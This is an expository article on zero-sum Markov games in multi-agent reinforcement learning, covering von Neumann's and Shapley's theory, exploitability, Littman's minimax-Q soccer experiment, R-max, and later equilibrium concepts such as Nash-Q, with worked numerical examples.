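# Zero-sum Markov games in multi-agent reinforcement learning, from minimax-Q to present-day self-play

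## Zero-sum Markov games and what it means to solve one

A zero-sum Markov game is a mathematical model of two players who act repeatedly in a shared environment, where whatever one player gains the other loses. At each step, each player chooses an action, and the current state of the environment and the two actions together determine a reward and the probability of each possible next state. Game theorists usually call this model a stochastic game. It covers chess and Go, as well as games in which both players move at once. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in one environment, adopted the model in the 1990s.

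The theory is much older than that. John von Neumann settled the single-round case in 1928, and Lloyd Shapley extended the result to games with many states in 1953. The one-player version, the Markov decision process on which most reinforcement learning is based, came later, when Richard Bellman described it in 1957.

### One round: the minimax theorem

Suppose an attacker goes left or right and a defender, choosing at the same moment, guesses which. A wrong guess gives the attacker one point. A right guess gives nothing, and for now the game ends there either way. A matrix holds everything there is to know about this game:

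| | Defender guesses left | Defender guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker goes left | 0 | 1 |
| Attacker goes right | 1 | 0 |

The attacker chooses an action a to maximise the payoff, and the defender chooses an action b to minimise it. The attacker gets 0 if it must commit to one action that the defender knows, but 1 if the defender must commit to one guess that the attacker knows. With fixed choices, the value of the game therefore depends on who has to commit.

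Random choice removes the ambiguity. Let p(a) be the probability with which the attacker takes each action and q(b) the probability of each guess, and let A(a, b) be the entry of the matrix. Von Neumann proved that for every finite matrix

max over p of min over q of Σ p(a) A(a, b) q(b) = min over q of max over p of Σ p(a) A(a, b) q(b).

On the left, the attacker commits to its probabilities first and the defender replies knowing them. On the right, the defender commits first and the attacker replies. Von Stengel (2022) points out in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* that the player who replies may know the probabilities but not the action drawn from them. The number that both sides equal is the value of the game.

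Finding it means maximising a linear quantity under linear inequalities. This is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The attacker goes left with probability p and looks for the largest payoff v that it can guarantee. If the defender guesses left, the attacker scores only by going right, so it needs 1 − p ≥ v. If the defender guesses right, the attacker needs p ≥ v. Adding the two inequalities gives 2v ≤ 1, so the best guarantee is v = 1/2, at p = 1/2. These inequalities also cover a defender who guesses at random, because the payoff against a mixture is an average of the payoffs against the single guesses. A larger matrix works the same way, with one inequality for each action of the opponent.

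The defender also has a linear program, which finds the smallest u that caps the attacker's score, and its value is also 1/2. The two programs are duals, and the duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that such a pair has equal optimal values, which proves von Neumann's minimax theorem. In October 1947 George Dantzig explained his new ideas on linear programming to von Neumann, who, as von Stengel recounts, responded with a lecture on duality and conjectured that it was equivalent to his own theorem. Deriving the minimax theorem from duality is easy, but Dantzig's 1951 proof of the converse had a gap that Ilan Adler closed only in 2013.

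### Many states: Shapley's model

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, let the players move from one matrix game to another, with the actions in the current game affecting which one comes next. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call this the first general dynamic model of a game. In present-day notation a zero-sum Markov game consists of

- a set of states s;
- for each state, the actions a of the maximising player and b of the minimising player;
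- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a, b), the chance that the next state is s′;
- a reward r(s, a, b), which the minimising player pays to the maximising player;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which scales down a reward by a factor of γ for each step of delay.

A Markov decision process is the special case in which the minimising player has only one action in every state, so only the maximising player makes choices. A matrix game is the special case with one state and one round.

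The attacker and defender can now play more than one round. A wrong guess still scores 1 and ends the game, but after a right guess they play again, with discount factor γ = 0.9. The game has two states, one in which they play and an end state.

The discount can be read as a chance that the game stops. Instead of discounting, Shapley assumed that every step has some positive chance of ending the game, whatever the players do. Raghavan's *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games* notes that the analysis is equivalent. Under this reading, a referee ends the game with probability 0.1 after each right guess, and the attacker's expected discounted score is its chance of ever scoring. Either approach keeps the total finite: if no reward exceeds M in size, no total exceeds M/(1 − γ). Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement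 learning*, the 1994 paper that brought the model into machine learning, observes that some undiscounted games have no optimal policy, because it is always better to put off a risky action a little longer.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It is stationary if it depends only on the current state and ignores how play got there. Write π for a policy of the maximising player and σ for one of the minimising player. Their expected return from state s is

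V(s; π, σ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and E is the average over all the randomness in the policies and the transitions.

What would it mean to solve such a game? In a Markov decision process some policy is at least as good as every other from every state, and solving the process means finding it. A game usually has no such policy, because how well π does depends on σ. Littman's answer, which is von Neumann's carried over, is to judge each policy by the opponent that makes it look worst. The value of the game from state s is the best such guarantee,

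V(s) = max over π of min over σ of V(s; π, σ),

and Shapley proved that the order of max and min again makes no difference. To solve the game is to find a policy that guarantees V(s), and usually V(s) as well. The standard is a cautious one. A policy that meets it may win less from a weak opponent than a policy built to punish that opponent's habits.

### Shapley's recursion

Suppose for a moment that we knew the value of every state. Then the choice facing the players in state s would be a one-round matrix game with the entries

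Q(s, a, b) = r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′),

the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the players land, averaged over the possible next states. The value of s must be the value of that matrix game:

V(s) = val[Q(s, ·, ·)],

where val is the number that the linear program returns. This looks circular, since V appears on both sides. Shapley's way out was to start from any guess V₀, build the matrices from it, solve them, call the results V₁, and repeat. For a Markov decision process the same procedure goes by the name of value iteration, and Bowling and Veloso (2000), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe Shapley's algorithm as value iteration with the value of a matrix game in place of the maximum over actions.

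In the example only the live state matters. If its current estimate is V, the matrix has γV on the diagonal, where the guess is right and play goes on, and 1 elsewhere. The attacker's best policy in that matrix is to go each way half the time, and the value is (1 + 0.9V)/2. Starting from 0, the estimates run

0, 0.5, 0.725, 0.826, …

The 0.5 is the value of the one-round game solved above, and each later number is the value of the game cut off after one more round. The limit satisfies V = (1 + 0.9V)/2, so V = 10/11, or about 0.909.

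The convergence is no accident of this game, and the proof is short. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, sets out Shapley's argument step by step. It begins with a fact about single matrices: if two matrices of the same shape differ by at most ε in every entry, their values differ by at most ε. The maximising player can carry its policy over from one matrix to the other and lose no more than ε against any reply, and the same holds for the minimising player. Now take two different guesses V and W about the values of the states and build the matrices from each. The rewards are the same, so the entries differ only in the term γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b)(V(s′) − W(s′)). The probabilities add up to one, which makes the sum an average, and an average cannot exceed the largest difference. Writing T for one full pass of the procedure and ‖·‖ for the largest difference over all states,

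‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ ‖V − W‖.

Mathematicians call such an operator a γ-contraction. Each pass shrinks the distance between any two guesses to at most γ times what it was. The operator can't have two different fixed points, because a pass would leave the distance between them unchanged when it has to shrink it. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists. After n passes, the error is at most γⁿ times the initial error.

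That bound can be loose. In the example, it guarantees an error below 0.01 only after 43 passes, but six are enough. This is because the guess is right only half the time under the best policies, so only half of any error in V carries over to the next pass.

It remains to show that the fixed point V is the value of the infinite game. Suppose the attacker plays, in every state, an optimal policy for the matrix built from V, and the game stops after t steps, with the attacker receiving V of the state reached as a final payoff. In this shortened game the attacker gets at least V of the starting state, however the defender plays or uses the history. The real game differs only in what happens after step t, and discounting shrinks that difference to at most a constant times γᵗ, which goes to zero as t grows. The same argument works for the defender with the roles reversed. Since the attacker's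 policy is stationary, a player loses nothing by ignoring the past, even against an opponent who remembers all of it.

The values themselves need not be tidy numbers. Raghavan works through a game with γ = 0.5 in which the players stay in a state and the row player collects 3 if both choose their first action, or 1 if both choose their second, while any mismatch pays nothing and ends the game in effect. The iterates are 0.75, then 0.977, then 1.043, and the limit is (−4 + 2√13)/3, about 1.070. That number is irrational although every number in the rules is rational, so no finite sequence of additions, multiplications and divisions can reach it. (The row player's best policy there is also less obvious than a coin toss. It picks the action that can pay 3 only about 30% of the time, because the column player has more reason to guard against it.)

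Shapley's procedure can also be slow, and later authors looked for faster ones. Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp fixed one player's optimal policy for the current matrices, then fully solved the resulting Markov decision process for the other player before updating the values. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak fixed both players' policies at each pass and computed the exact values of those policies, which resembles Newton's method for solving equations. They could prove convergence only under a restriction on the transition probabilities and the discount. In tests that Raghavan reports, on random games with 15 states and 15 actions per state, their method was the fastest whenever it converged.

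### Why the attacker has to randomise

An attacker who always goes left gets 0 in the repeated game, just as in the single round, because the defender guesses left every time and play continues until discounting leaves nothing to win. Any deterministic stationary policy fails here for the same reason, so the attacker has to randomize to keep the defender from predicting the next move.

Players do not need to randomize when moves alternate and both see everything, as in chess, because only one of them has a choice to make in any given state. The matrix for that state has a single column or a single row, so its value is the largest or smallest entry, and the player can attain it with a single action. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, uses the same observation to show that a Markov decision process always has an optimal policy without randomness. Littman notes that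 for games with alternating turns, such as backgammon, one can skip the linear program and compute max over a of min over b of Q(s, a, b) directly.

Moving in turn changes the game only if the second player sees the first player's move. If the attacker wrote "left" or "right" on a slip of paper and sealed it before the defender guessed, the attacker would move first, but the game would still be the one in the table.

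When information is hidden, as the opponent's cards are in poker, a policy can depend only on what its player has observed, and a player may need to choose randomly even when players take turns. The value of a position also depends on how each player would have acted on the way there, because that determines what the other can infer. Shapley's state-by-state recursion therefore cannot be applied without modification.

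### Best responses and equilibria

A best response to a fixed policy σ is a policy π that achieves the highest possible return against it or, for the minimising player, one that holds the maximising player's return as low as possible. If σ is also stationary, the opponent's random choices can be treated as part of the environment, so computing a best response is a one-player problem, a Markov decision process.

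A Nash equilibrium is a pair (π, σ) in which each policy is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. In the example's equilibrium, both players choose left and right with equal probability. A zero-sum game has a unique value but can have more than one equilibrium, so Bowling and Veloso's statement that the equilibrium is unique is slightly too strong. For instance, if the attacker had a third action identical to "left", it could divide its 50% between the two copies in any proportion, and each division would be a different equilibrium policy.

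In a zero-sum game this abundance does no harm. Take two equilibria, (π, σ) and (π′, σ′), and leave out the state for brevity. Because π is a best response to σ, switching to π′ cannot help the attacker. Because σ′ is a best response to π′, switching from σ to σ′ cannot hurt the defender. Together,

V(π, σ) ≥ V(π′, σ) ≥ V(π′, σ′).

Exchanging the roles of the two pairs gives the same chain in the other direction, so all of these numbers are equal and every equilibrium has the same value. The pair (π′, σ) is also an equilibrium, because no policy earns more than V(π, σ) against σ, and π′ earns exactly that. The same goes for (π, σ′). A player can therefore compute an equilibrium policy without agreeing with anyone on which equilibrium to play, and still be sure of the value. Games that are not zero-sum generally lack this property, which causes much of the difficulty of learning in them.

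### Measuring how far a policy falls short

Learning programs rarely reach an equilibrium exactly, so researchers need a measure of the remaining distance. The exploitability of a policy is the gap between the value of the game and the policy's result against a best response:

exploitability of π = V(s) − min over σ′ of V(s; π, σ′)

exploitability of σ = max over π′ of V(s; π′, σ) − V(s)

If a defender guesses left 60% of the time, the attacker's best response is to go right every time. The attacker then scores with probability 0.6 in each round and otherwise plays on, so its return W satisfies W = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 × W, which gives W = 0.9375. The value of the game is 0.909, so the defender's exploitability is about 0.028. Similar calculations give the other rows below.

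| Policy | Attacker's return when the opponent plays a best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker goes left 50% of the time | 0.909 | 0 |
| Attacker goes left 60% of the time | 0.870 | 0.040 |
| Attacker always goes left | 0 | 0.909 |
| Defender guesses left 50% of the time | 0.909 | 0 |
| Defender guesses left 60% of the time | 0.9375 | 0.028 |
| Defender always guesses left | 1 | 0.091 |

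The attacker loses ten times as much by being predictable as the defender does. A defender who reveals its whole strategy loses only a point it would probably have lost anyway.

An ordinary match can fail to reveal these weaknesses. Against the 60% defender, the equilibrium attacker, who goes each way half the time, gets a return of 10/11, the same as against a perfect defender. An attacker gains from the defender's bias only by going right more often than left. The attacker who always goes right exploits the bias most but otherwise plays badly, since a defender who always guessed that it would go right would hold its return to 0.

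For a pair of policies the usual measure is the duality gap, the sum of the two exploitabilities. The value V(s) cancels in the sum and leaves

duality gap = max over π′ of V(s; π′, σ) − min over σ′ of V(s; π, σ′),

which is convenient, since one can compute it from two best responses without ever knowing what the game is worth. For the attacker who always goes left and the 60% defender it is 0.9375 − 0 = 0.9375.

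Papers agree more on the formulas than on what to call them. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses "exploitability" for a single player and calls the sum the duality gap. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) uses "exploitability" for the sum, and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) uses it for half the sum, which would turn 0.9375 into 0.469. All of these are zero exactly at an equilibrium, but readers need to check each paper's definition before comparing figures.

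### When nobody supplies the rules

Everything so far assumes that someone can write down P and r. Reinforcement learning drops that assumption: the program acts, observes the reward and the next state, and improves its policy from this experience alone. The classic method for a single player is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. It keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each standing for the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it moves one entry part of the way towards what has just happened:

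Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the move. The program never needs P, because the environment produces each next state with the right frequency, and averaging over many visits replaces the sum in the recursion. The estimates converge to the true values with probability one if the rewards are bounded, the program tries every action in every state infinitely often, and α shrinks at a suitable rate. Ding states the last condition as a requirement that the learning rates for each entry add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The steps then stay large enough to correct any starting error but become small enough for the noise to die out. The γ-contraction behind value iteration ensures there is only one set of values to converge to.

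Q-learning works without change against an opponent whose policy is fixed and stationary, because the opponent is then part of the environment. The policy Q-learning finds is a best response to that opponent. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) uses this idea to estimate how exploitable a fixed policy is in games too large for exact computation, by training a reinforcement learner against the policy and recording how much the learner wins. A learner that misses the best response wins less than the best response would, so the method tends to underestimate exploitability.

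If the opponent is also learning, the guarantee no longer holds, because the consequences of the same action in the same state change during training. Q-learning also ends by picking the single action with the highest estimate, and an attacker who does that in the left-or-right game scores 0. Littman's minimax-Q addresses both problems by storing Q(s, a, b) for pairs of actions and replacing Q-learning's maximum with Shapley's matrix-game value.

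## Minimax-Q and the soccer experiment of 1994

Michael Littman came to Markov games through a video game called "sumo", which his mentor David Ackley had designed. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019), Littman recalls realising that Q-learning could not find a good strategy for it, because a player needs some random behaviour to fake out the opponent. He developed minimax-Q in response and tested it in 1994 on a small game of soccer.

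### Why Q-learning fails against another learner

If the opponent is also learning, a Q-learner's table mixes in results from policies the opponent has since abandoned. Littman calls training two Q-learners together mathematically unjustified and warns that they tend to "lock up", meaning that both stop improving too early. Joint training had still worked very well in some cases, notably Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon. Proofs of convergence for learners that adapt independently came much later, and *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) reviews several.

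Minimax-Q's table Q(s, a, b) avoids this because the rules of the game fix the probability of each next state given s, a and b, whatever the opponent learns. But the learner needs a larger table and has to observe the opponent's actions.

### The algorithm, line by line

With the settings of the soccer experiment, minimax-Q runs as follows.

1. Start with every Q(s, a, b) and every V(s) at 1, a policy π that gives all actions the same probability, and a learning rate α of 1.
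2. In the current state s, pick an action uniformly at random with probability 0.2. Otherwise draw one from π.
3. Observe the opponent's action b, the reward r and the next state s′, and set Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, b) + α [r + γV(s′)].
4. Solve the linear program for the matrix Q(s, ·, ·). Its solution becomes the policy in state s, and its value becomes V(s).
5. Multiply α by 0.9999954 and return to step 2.

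The random actions in step 2 matter because the linear program often gives some actions probability zero, and without exploration the learner would never correct the entries for those actions. Exploration does not bias the estimates, since step 3 uses V(s′), the value of good play from s′, whatever the learner does next.

Over a million steps, α falls from 1 to 0.01. The first update replaces an entry's starting guess with the new result, while the last ones move an entry about 1% of the way toward the new result. All entries share the same α, so if the learner first reaches an entry after 900,000 steps, that update moves it less than 2% of the way from its starting value to the new result.

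For an update by hand, take the repeated left-or-right game with γ = 0.9, and suppose the attacker's table for the live state has reached these values:

| | Defender guesses left | Defender guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker goes left | 0.6 | 1 |
| Attacker goes right | 1 | 0.6 |

The attacker goes each way half the time, and V is 0.8. If the attacker goes left and the defender guesses left, the reward is 0 and play continues. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. With a learning rate of α = 0.5, the top-left entry of the Q table changes from 0.6 to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.66.

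The next step is to solve the linear program. If the attacker goes left with probability p, it expects 0.66p + (1 − p) when the defender guesses left and p + 0.6(1 − p) when the defender guesses right. The smaller of these two values is largest when they are equal, at p = 0.4/0.74, or about 0.54. V rises from 0.8 to 0.816 as it converges to the true value of 0.909.

The defender has just caught the attacker going left, yet the attacker will now go left slightly more often, because getting caught was less bad than the old entry implied. A Q-learner with both estimates at 0.8 would instead lower the one for left to 0.76 and go right next time, as a watchful defender would expect.

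### The soccer game

Two players, A and B, occupy different squares of a 4 by 5 grid, and one of them has the ball. On each turn, both simultaneously choose to move north, south, east or west, or to stand still. The two moves then take effect in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the ball goes to the other player, so a good defender stands where the attacker wants to go. Carrying the ball into the correct goal scores one point, after which the players return to their starting squares and one of them gets the ball at random. The discount factor is 0.9.

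There are 760 ways to place the two players and the ball. A minimax-Q table therefore has 19,000 entries, against 3,800 for Q-learning.

An attacker has to randomise here for the same reason as in the left-or-right game. In one position Littman shows, the attacker can guarantee an opening only by choosing at random between standing still and moving south. If the attacker always makes the same choice, a clever defender can block it indefinitely.

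Littman trained four policies for a million steps each. MR and MM learned by minimax-Q, MR against an opponent that moved at random and MM against another minimax-Q learner. QR and QQ learned by Q-learning, QR against a random opponent and QQ against another Q-learner. Each test lasted 100,000 steps. In place of the discount, every step had a 0.1 chance of ending the game in a draw. The percentages below cover only games in which a player scored.

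| Policy | Against a random opponent | Against the hand-built policy | Against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | won 99.3% of 6,500 | won 48.1% of 4,300 | won 35.0% of 4,300 |
| MM | won 99.3% of 7,200 | won 53.7% of 5,300 | won 37.5% of 4,400 |
| QR | won 99.4% of 11,300 | won 26.1% of 14,300 | won 0.0% of 5,500 |
| QQ | won 99.5% of 8,600 | won 76.3% of 3,300 | won 0.0% of 1,200 |

All four policies crushed the random opponent. QR, which had trained for exactly this match, also scored the most often.

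The hand-built policy was deterministic, with simple rules for scoring and blocking. The minimax-Q policies roughly broke even with it, while the two Q-learning policies had very different results. Littman examined both and attributed the difference to luck. QQ happened to have learned a defence that worked well against this opponent, and a slightly different opponent could have reversed the result. MM did somewhat better than MR, a sign that learning was incomplete, since in the limit a minimax-Q policy should not depend on its training partner. Until then, the partner affects which states the learner practises, and a strong partner leads it into the important ones more often.

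On these two tests alone, QQ would pass for the best of the four.

### The challenger test

For the third test, Littman froze each policy and trained a new Q-learner to beat it, using the same procedure as for QR. Q-learning can find a best response to a frozen policy, so the test estimates the policy's exploitability. From 2019, researchers ran this test on much larger systems.

QR and QQ never scored against their challengers because, as Littman notes, every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. Q-learning produces a deterministic policy, so once an attacker stops learning, it always makes the same move in the same position. Over repeated encounters, the challenger learns which square the attacker is about to enter and stands there, so the attacker keeps losing the ball.

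MR and MM did score, but they won only 35.0% and 37.5% of decided games, respectively. The game treats both sides alike, so its value is zero, and an equilibrium policy would win at least half of the decided games against any challenger. Neither policy was therefore an equilibrium. Littman concluded that a million steps against a random opponent had been too few for MR. He called MM "beatable but only barely so", which overstates its strength, since it lost five of every eight decided games. A million steps come to about 53 visits per entry on average, and many entries would have had far fewer while α was still large. The challengers had also trained for only a million steps, so stronger ones may exist.

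The percentages also do not show how rarely QQ conceded a goal. With one draw in every ten steps, each test contained about 10,000 draws, and QQ conceded only 1,200 goals. MR conceded about 2,800 and scored 1,500, while MM conceded about 2,750 and scored 1,650. Their net losses were about 1,300 and 1,100 goals, close to QQ's 1,200, while QR's was 5,500. Dividing these by the 10,000 draws gives estimates of the discounted return, which put the exploitability of MR, MM and QQ at 0.11 to 0.13 and that of QR at 0.55.

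By that measure, minimax-Q had not yet beaten the luckier of the two Q-learners. Its advantage was that more training could bring its policy closer to equilibrium, while a Q-learner's deterministic attack would still be blocked by a defender who had learned it, however long the Q-learner trained.

### The missing proof

Littman could not prove that minimax-Q converges when he wrote the 1994 paper, "although it sure seemed like it should", and later worked out a proof with Csaba Szepesvári. Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, treated Q-learning and minimax-Q as two cases of one procedure, differing only in how they reduce the entries for a state to a single number. Q-learning takes the maximum, while minimax-Q takes the value of the matrix game.

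The proof requires the summary to be a non-expansion, meaning that if no entry changes by more than ε, the summary changes by at most ε. The maximum has this property, and so does the value of a matrix game, by the fact about matrices at the start of Shapley's argument. Some natural choices lack it, including the Boltzmann-weighted average, which gives larger entries exponentially more weight.

Suppose first that V already held the true values. Each update of Q(s, a, b) would then average one more noisy sample of r + γV(s′) into the entry, and a theorem of Robbins and Monro guarantees that such averages converge to the correct mean. V is actually wrong, but by no more than the largest error E anywhere in the Q table, because the summary is a non-expansion. After discounting, the samples are off by at most γE on average. As the old values lose weight in the averages, the largest error falls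 towards γE, then towards γ²E, and so on to zero. Szepesvári and Littman (1999) published the general theorem in a journal article, *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, with minimax-Q among its applications.

Minimax-Q needs the same conditions on the learning rate α as Q-learning to guarantee convergence. The soccer experiment broke one of them, which requires the learning rates for each entry to add up to infinity. Littman multiplied α by 0.9999954 at every step, so the learning rates for all entries together could never add up to more than about 217,000. The convergence theorem therefore covers the update rule but not Littman's schedule, under which learning would eventually have stopped whether or not the values had converged.

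### Opponents who hide part of the game

The theorem also requires the players to try every pair of actions in every state infinitely often. A single-agent Q-learner can meet this condition by exploring, but a minimax-Q learner controls only its own action a. The opponent may never play some actions b, or may keep the game from reaching some states.

Uther and Veloso (2003), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, written in 1997, called this a major problem and found minimax-Q almost useless in their own, larger soccer game without a fix. Their tables started at 0, so a winning move looked worthless until the opponent had tried every possible reply and failed to stop it. They fixed this by giving each untried entry the lowest value already seen for the same learner action. Littman's starting value of 1 has the opposite bias, since it makes an untried reply look harmless. His experiment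 also hid the problem, because every training opponent moved at random at least a fifth of the time.

Littman accepts the criticism in his retrospective. An opponent in a zero-sum game has no reason to cooperate, and a minimax-Q learner that has seen only a fraction of the states may play extremely badly during testing. In response, he points to a different algorithm, R-max.

### R-max

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) has the learner build an explicit model of the game, with an estimated reward and transition probabilities for every state and pair of actions. Every entry starts as unknown. The model treats an unknown entry as if it gave the largest possible reward, Rmax, and led to an imaginary state that gives Rmax for ever. The learner solves this model and follows the resulting policy for T steps, or until it has tried some entry often enough to call it known. It then updates the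 model with the observed frequencies and solves it again. The learner needs no separate rule for exploration, because the high rewards assigned to unknown entries steer its policy towards them.

The opponent can keep the learner in familiar states, but only by letting it collect a near-optimal reward there. Since the model is at least as favorable to the learner as the real game, the learner's policy guarantees at least as much in the model as the best policy does in the real game. Apart from small errors in the known entries, the two games differ only on runs that reach an unknown entry. If the chance of reaching one within T steps is below η/Rmax, for some small η, the learner's real average reward is within η of the optimum. Otherwise, the learner will soon learn something new.

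With N states and k actions per player, the learner has only Nk² entries to learn, so the number of unprofitable phases is limited. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's average reward comes within 2ε of the optimum after a number of steps polynomial in N, k, T, 1/ε and 1/δ, where T is the time a best policy needs before its average reward is reliably within ε of its long-run level. They use average reward because under discounting a learner could never make up for its early losses. Unlike the minimax-Q theorem, this one holds even if the learner never sees some states, but it assumes that the learner can observe the opponent's actions and knows Rmax in advance.

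A polynomial bound can still be very large. The proof requires more than (4NT·Rmax/ε)³ visits to an entry before it counts as known. For Littman's soccer game, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, T = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 28 quadrillion visits to each of the 19,000 entries. Brafman and Tennenholtz admitted that they had little idea how well R-max would do in practice.

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games*, Bab and Brafman (2008) instead set the number of visits at 50, 100 or 200 and compared the algorithms directly. In one of their games, an attacker on a 3 by 3 grid tries to get past a defender to the right-hand column. The attacker averages about 21.4 points per step under equilibrium play and about 16.3 under random play. Two minimax-Q learners came within half a point of the equilibrium average in the first million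 rounds. But against an R-max defender, the minimax-Q attacker's average rose quickly, fell back to about 17 and then hardly changed.

Bab and Brafman explain that weak attacks had succeeded while the R-max player was still exploring. By the time R-max defended properly, the attacker's learning rate was too low to correct its overestimate of those attacks. They also say that starting the minimax-Q tables at 0 may have contributed, so the result is weaker evidence against minimax-Q than it first appears. R-max was not the overall winner, because WoLF, an algorithm that adapts towards a best response instead of an equilibrium, did better in most matches between different kinds of learner.

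### Whether to freeze the policy at all

Another objection concerns the challenger test itself. A player that starts to favour one move becomes predictable, but if it keeps learning, it can notice the losses and change. Uther and Veloso let both sides learn throughout runs of 100,000 games, and ordinary Q-learning did better than minimax-Q, which narrowed the gap but never quite closed it. They attribute this to constant updates, which keep changing the Q-learner's preferred move so that, over time, its moves approximate the right mixture.

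They also tried a learner that counts how often the opponent has chosen each action and plays the best reply to those frequencies. They illustrate it with a single state:

| | Learner's first action | Learner's second action |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's first action (20% of the time) | 500 | 175 |
| Opponent's second action (30%) | 150 | 450 |
| Opponent's third action (50%) | 375 | 200 |

Minimax-Q would play the first action with probability 0.53 and guarantee itself an expected 292. The counting learner always plays the first action and expects 332.5, but if the opponent notices and switches to its second action, the counting learner gets only 150 until its counts reflect the change. The counting learner beat both Q-learning and minimax-Q while all the players kept learning, but Uther and Veloso concede that it would fail just as Q-learning did if it stopped learning.

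Littman grants that the split between training and testing is awkward, but he thinks it is reasonable to want a learning algorithm to produce a good policy that no longer learns, as is standard elsewhere in machine learning. He thinks both kinds of test are useful. His 1994 paper had already given a reason not to rely on constant adaptation, since a devious opponent could lead an adapting player into learning a poor policy and then exploit it.

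## Equilibrium concepts after 1994 and why the zero-sum case is special

The 1994 paper covered only zero-sum games. Littman recalls setting other games aside, hoping to have something to add about them by the next deadline. In a general-sum game, each player has its own reward, r₁ for the player who chooses a and r₂ for the player who chooses b, and both can gain or lose together. Zero-sum games are the special case r₂ = −r₁.

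Minimax-Q looks easy to extend to general-sum games. Each learner could keep two tables, Q₁(s, a, b) and Q₂(s, a, b), and replace the matrix game's value with the payoff a player should expect given both tables. In the decade after 1994, researchers tried several replacements, each based on a different idea of how the players would settle on their strategies.

### Five kinds of solution

Suppose two friends separately choose whether to go to a café or a park. Player 1 prefers the café and player 2 prefers the park, but going alone is worth nothing to either. Each entry gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

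| | Player 2 goes to the café | Player 2 goes to the park |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 goes to the café | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 goes to the park | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The other test game is matching pennies. Each player shows one side of a coin, and player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the sides match and loses one if they differ. Apart from labels and scale, this is one round of the left-or-right game.

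A minimax policy gives a player the highest average payoff that can be guaranteed against any opponent. In matching pennies, a player guarantees an average of 0 by showing each side half the time. In the meeting game, player 1 guarantees an average of 2/3 by going to the café a third of the time, and player 2 guarantees the same by going to the park a third of the time. But if both do this, player 2 is at the café two thirds of the time, so player 1 could average 4/3 by always going there.

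A Nash equilibrium rules out such missed gains. Matching pennies has only one, in which both players mix 50/50. The meeting game has three: both players go to the café, both go to the park, or each goes to their favourite place with probability 2/3. The mixed equilibrium gives each player an expected payoff of only 2/3, no more than the minimax guarantee. Equilibria of a zero-sum game are interchangeable, but in the meeting game, if player 1 follows the café equilibrium and player 2 follows the park one, they never meet.

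Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, from 1974, adds a mediator. The mediator draws a pair of actions from a joint distribution μ(a, b) that both players know, and tells each player only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying after hearing its part. For player 1 this means

Σ_b μ(a, b) r₁(a, b) ≥ Σ_b μ(a, b) r₁(a′, b) for every a and a′,

and player 2 has the matching condition. In the meeting game the mediator can toss a coin and send both friends to the same place, which gives each an average of 1.5.

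In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player must decide whether to obey before hearing anything, and the only alternative is an action chosen in advance:

Σ μ(a, b) r₁(a, b) ≥ Σ μ(a, b) r₁(a′, b) for every a′,

where both sums run over a and b. This is easier to satisfy. Imagine a mediator for rock-paper-scissors who always gives both players the same throw, each throw a third of the time. Every round is a draw. A player who opts out in advance faces a random throw and still averages 0, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated one, because a player told to throw rock knows that the opponent will too, and would switch to paper. In matching pennies both definitions leave only independent 50/50 play, while the coin toss in the meeting game satisfies both.

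Markov perfect equilibrium is the version of Nash equilibrium for games with many states. Each player's policy depends only on the current state, and the policies are best responses to each other from every state, including those that play would rarely reach. If the friends meet daily, going to the café every day is such an equilibrium, but taking turns is one only if the state records whose turn it is. In daily matching pennies, both players keep showing each side with probability one half. Every finite discounted game has at least one Markov perfect equilibrium in stationary policies.

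### Nash-Q and its successors

Junling Hu and Michael Wellman proposed Nash-Q in 1998. It updates each player's table towards that player's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the next state:

Q₁(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) Q₁(s, a, b) + α [r₁ + γ Nash₁(Q₁(s′, ·, ·), Q₂(s′, ·, ·))].

The learner has to maintain its opponent's table as well as its own, so it needs to observe the opponent's rewards. It also has to choose among equilibria, and then the convergence proof for minimax-Q no longer applies, because the proof requires the summary to be a non-expansion. Suppose the learner picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. If the café is worth 1.99 to player 1, the rule picks the park and player 1 gets 1. If the café is worth 2.01, the rule picks the café and player 1 gets 2.01, so a change of 0.02 in one entry changes the summary by 1.01.

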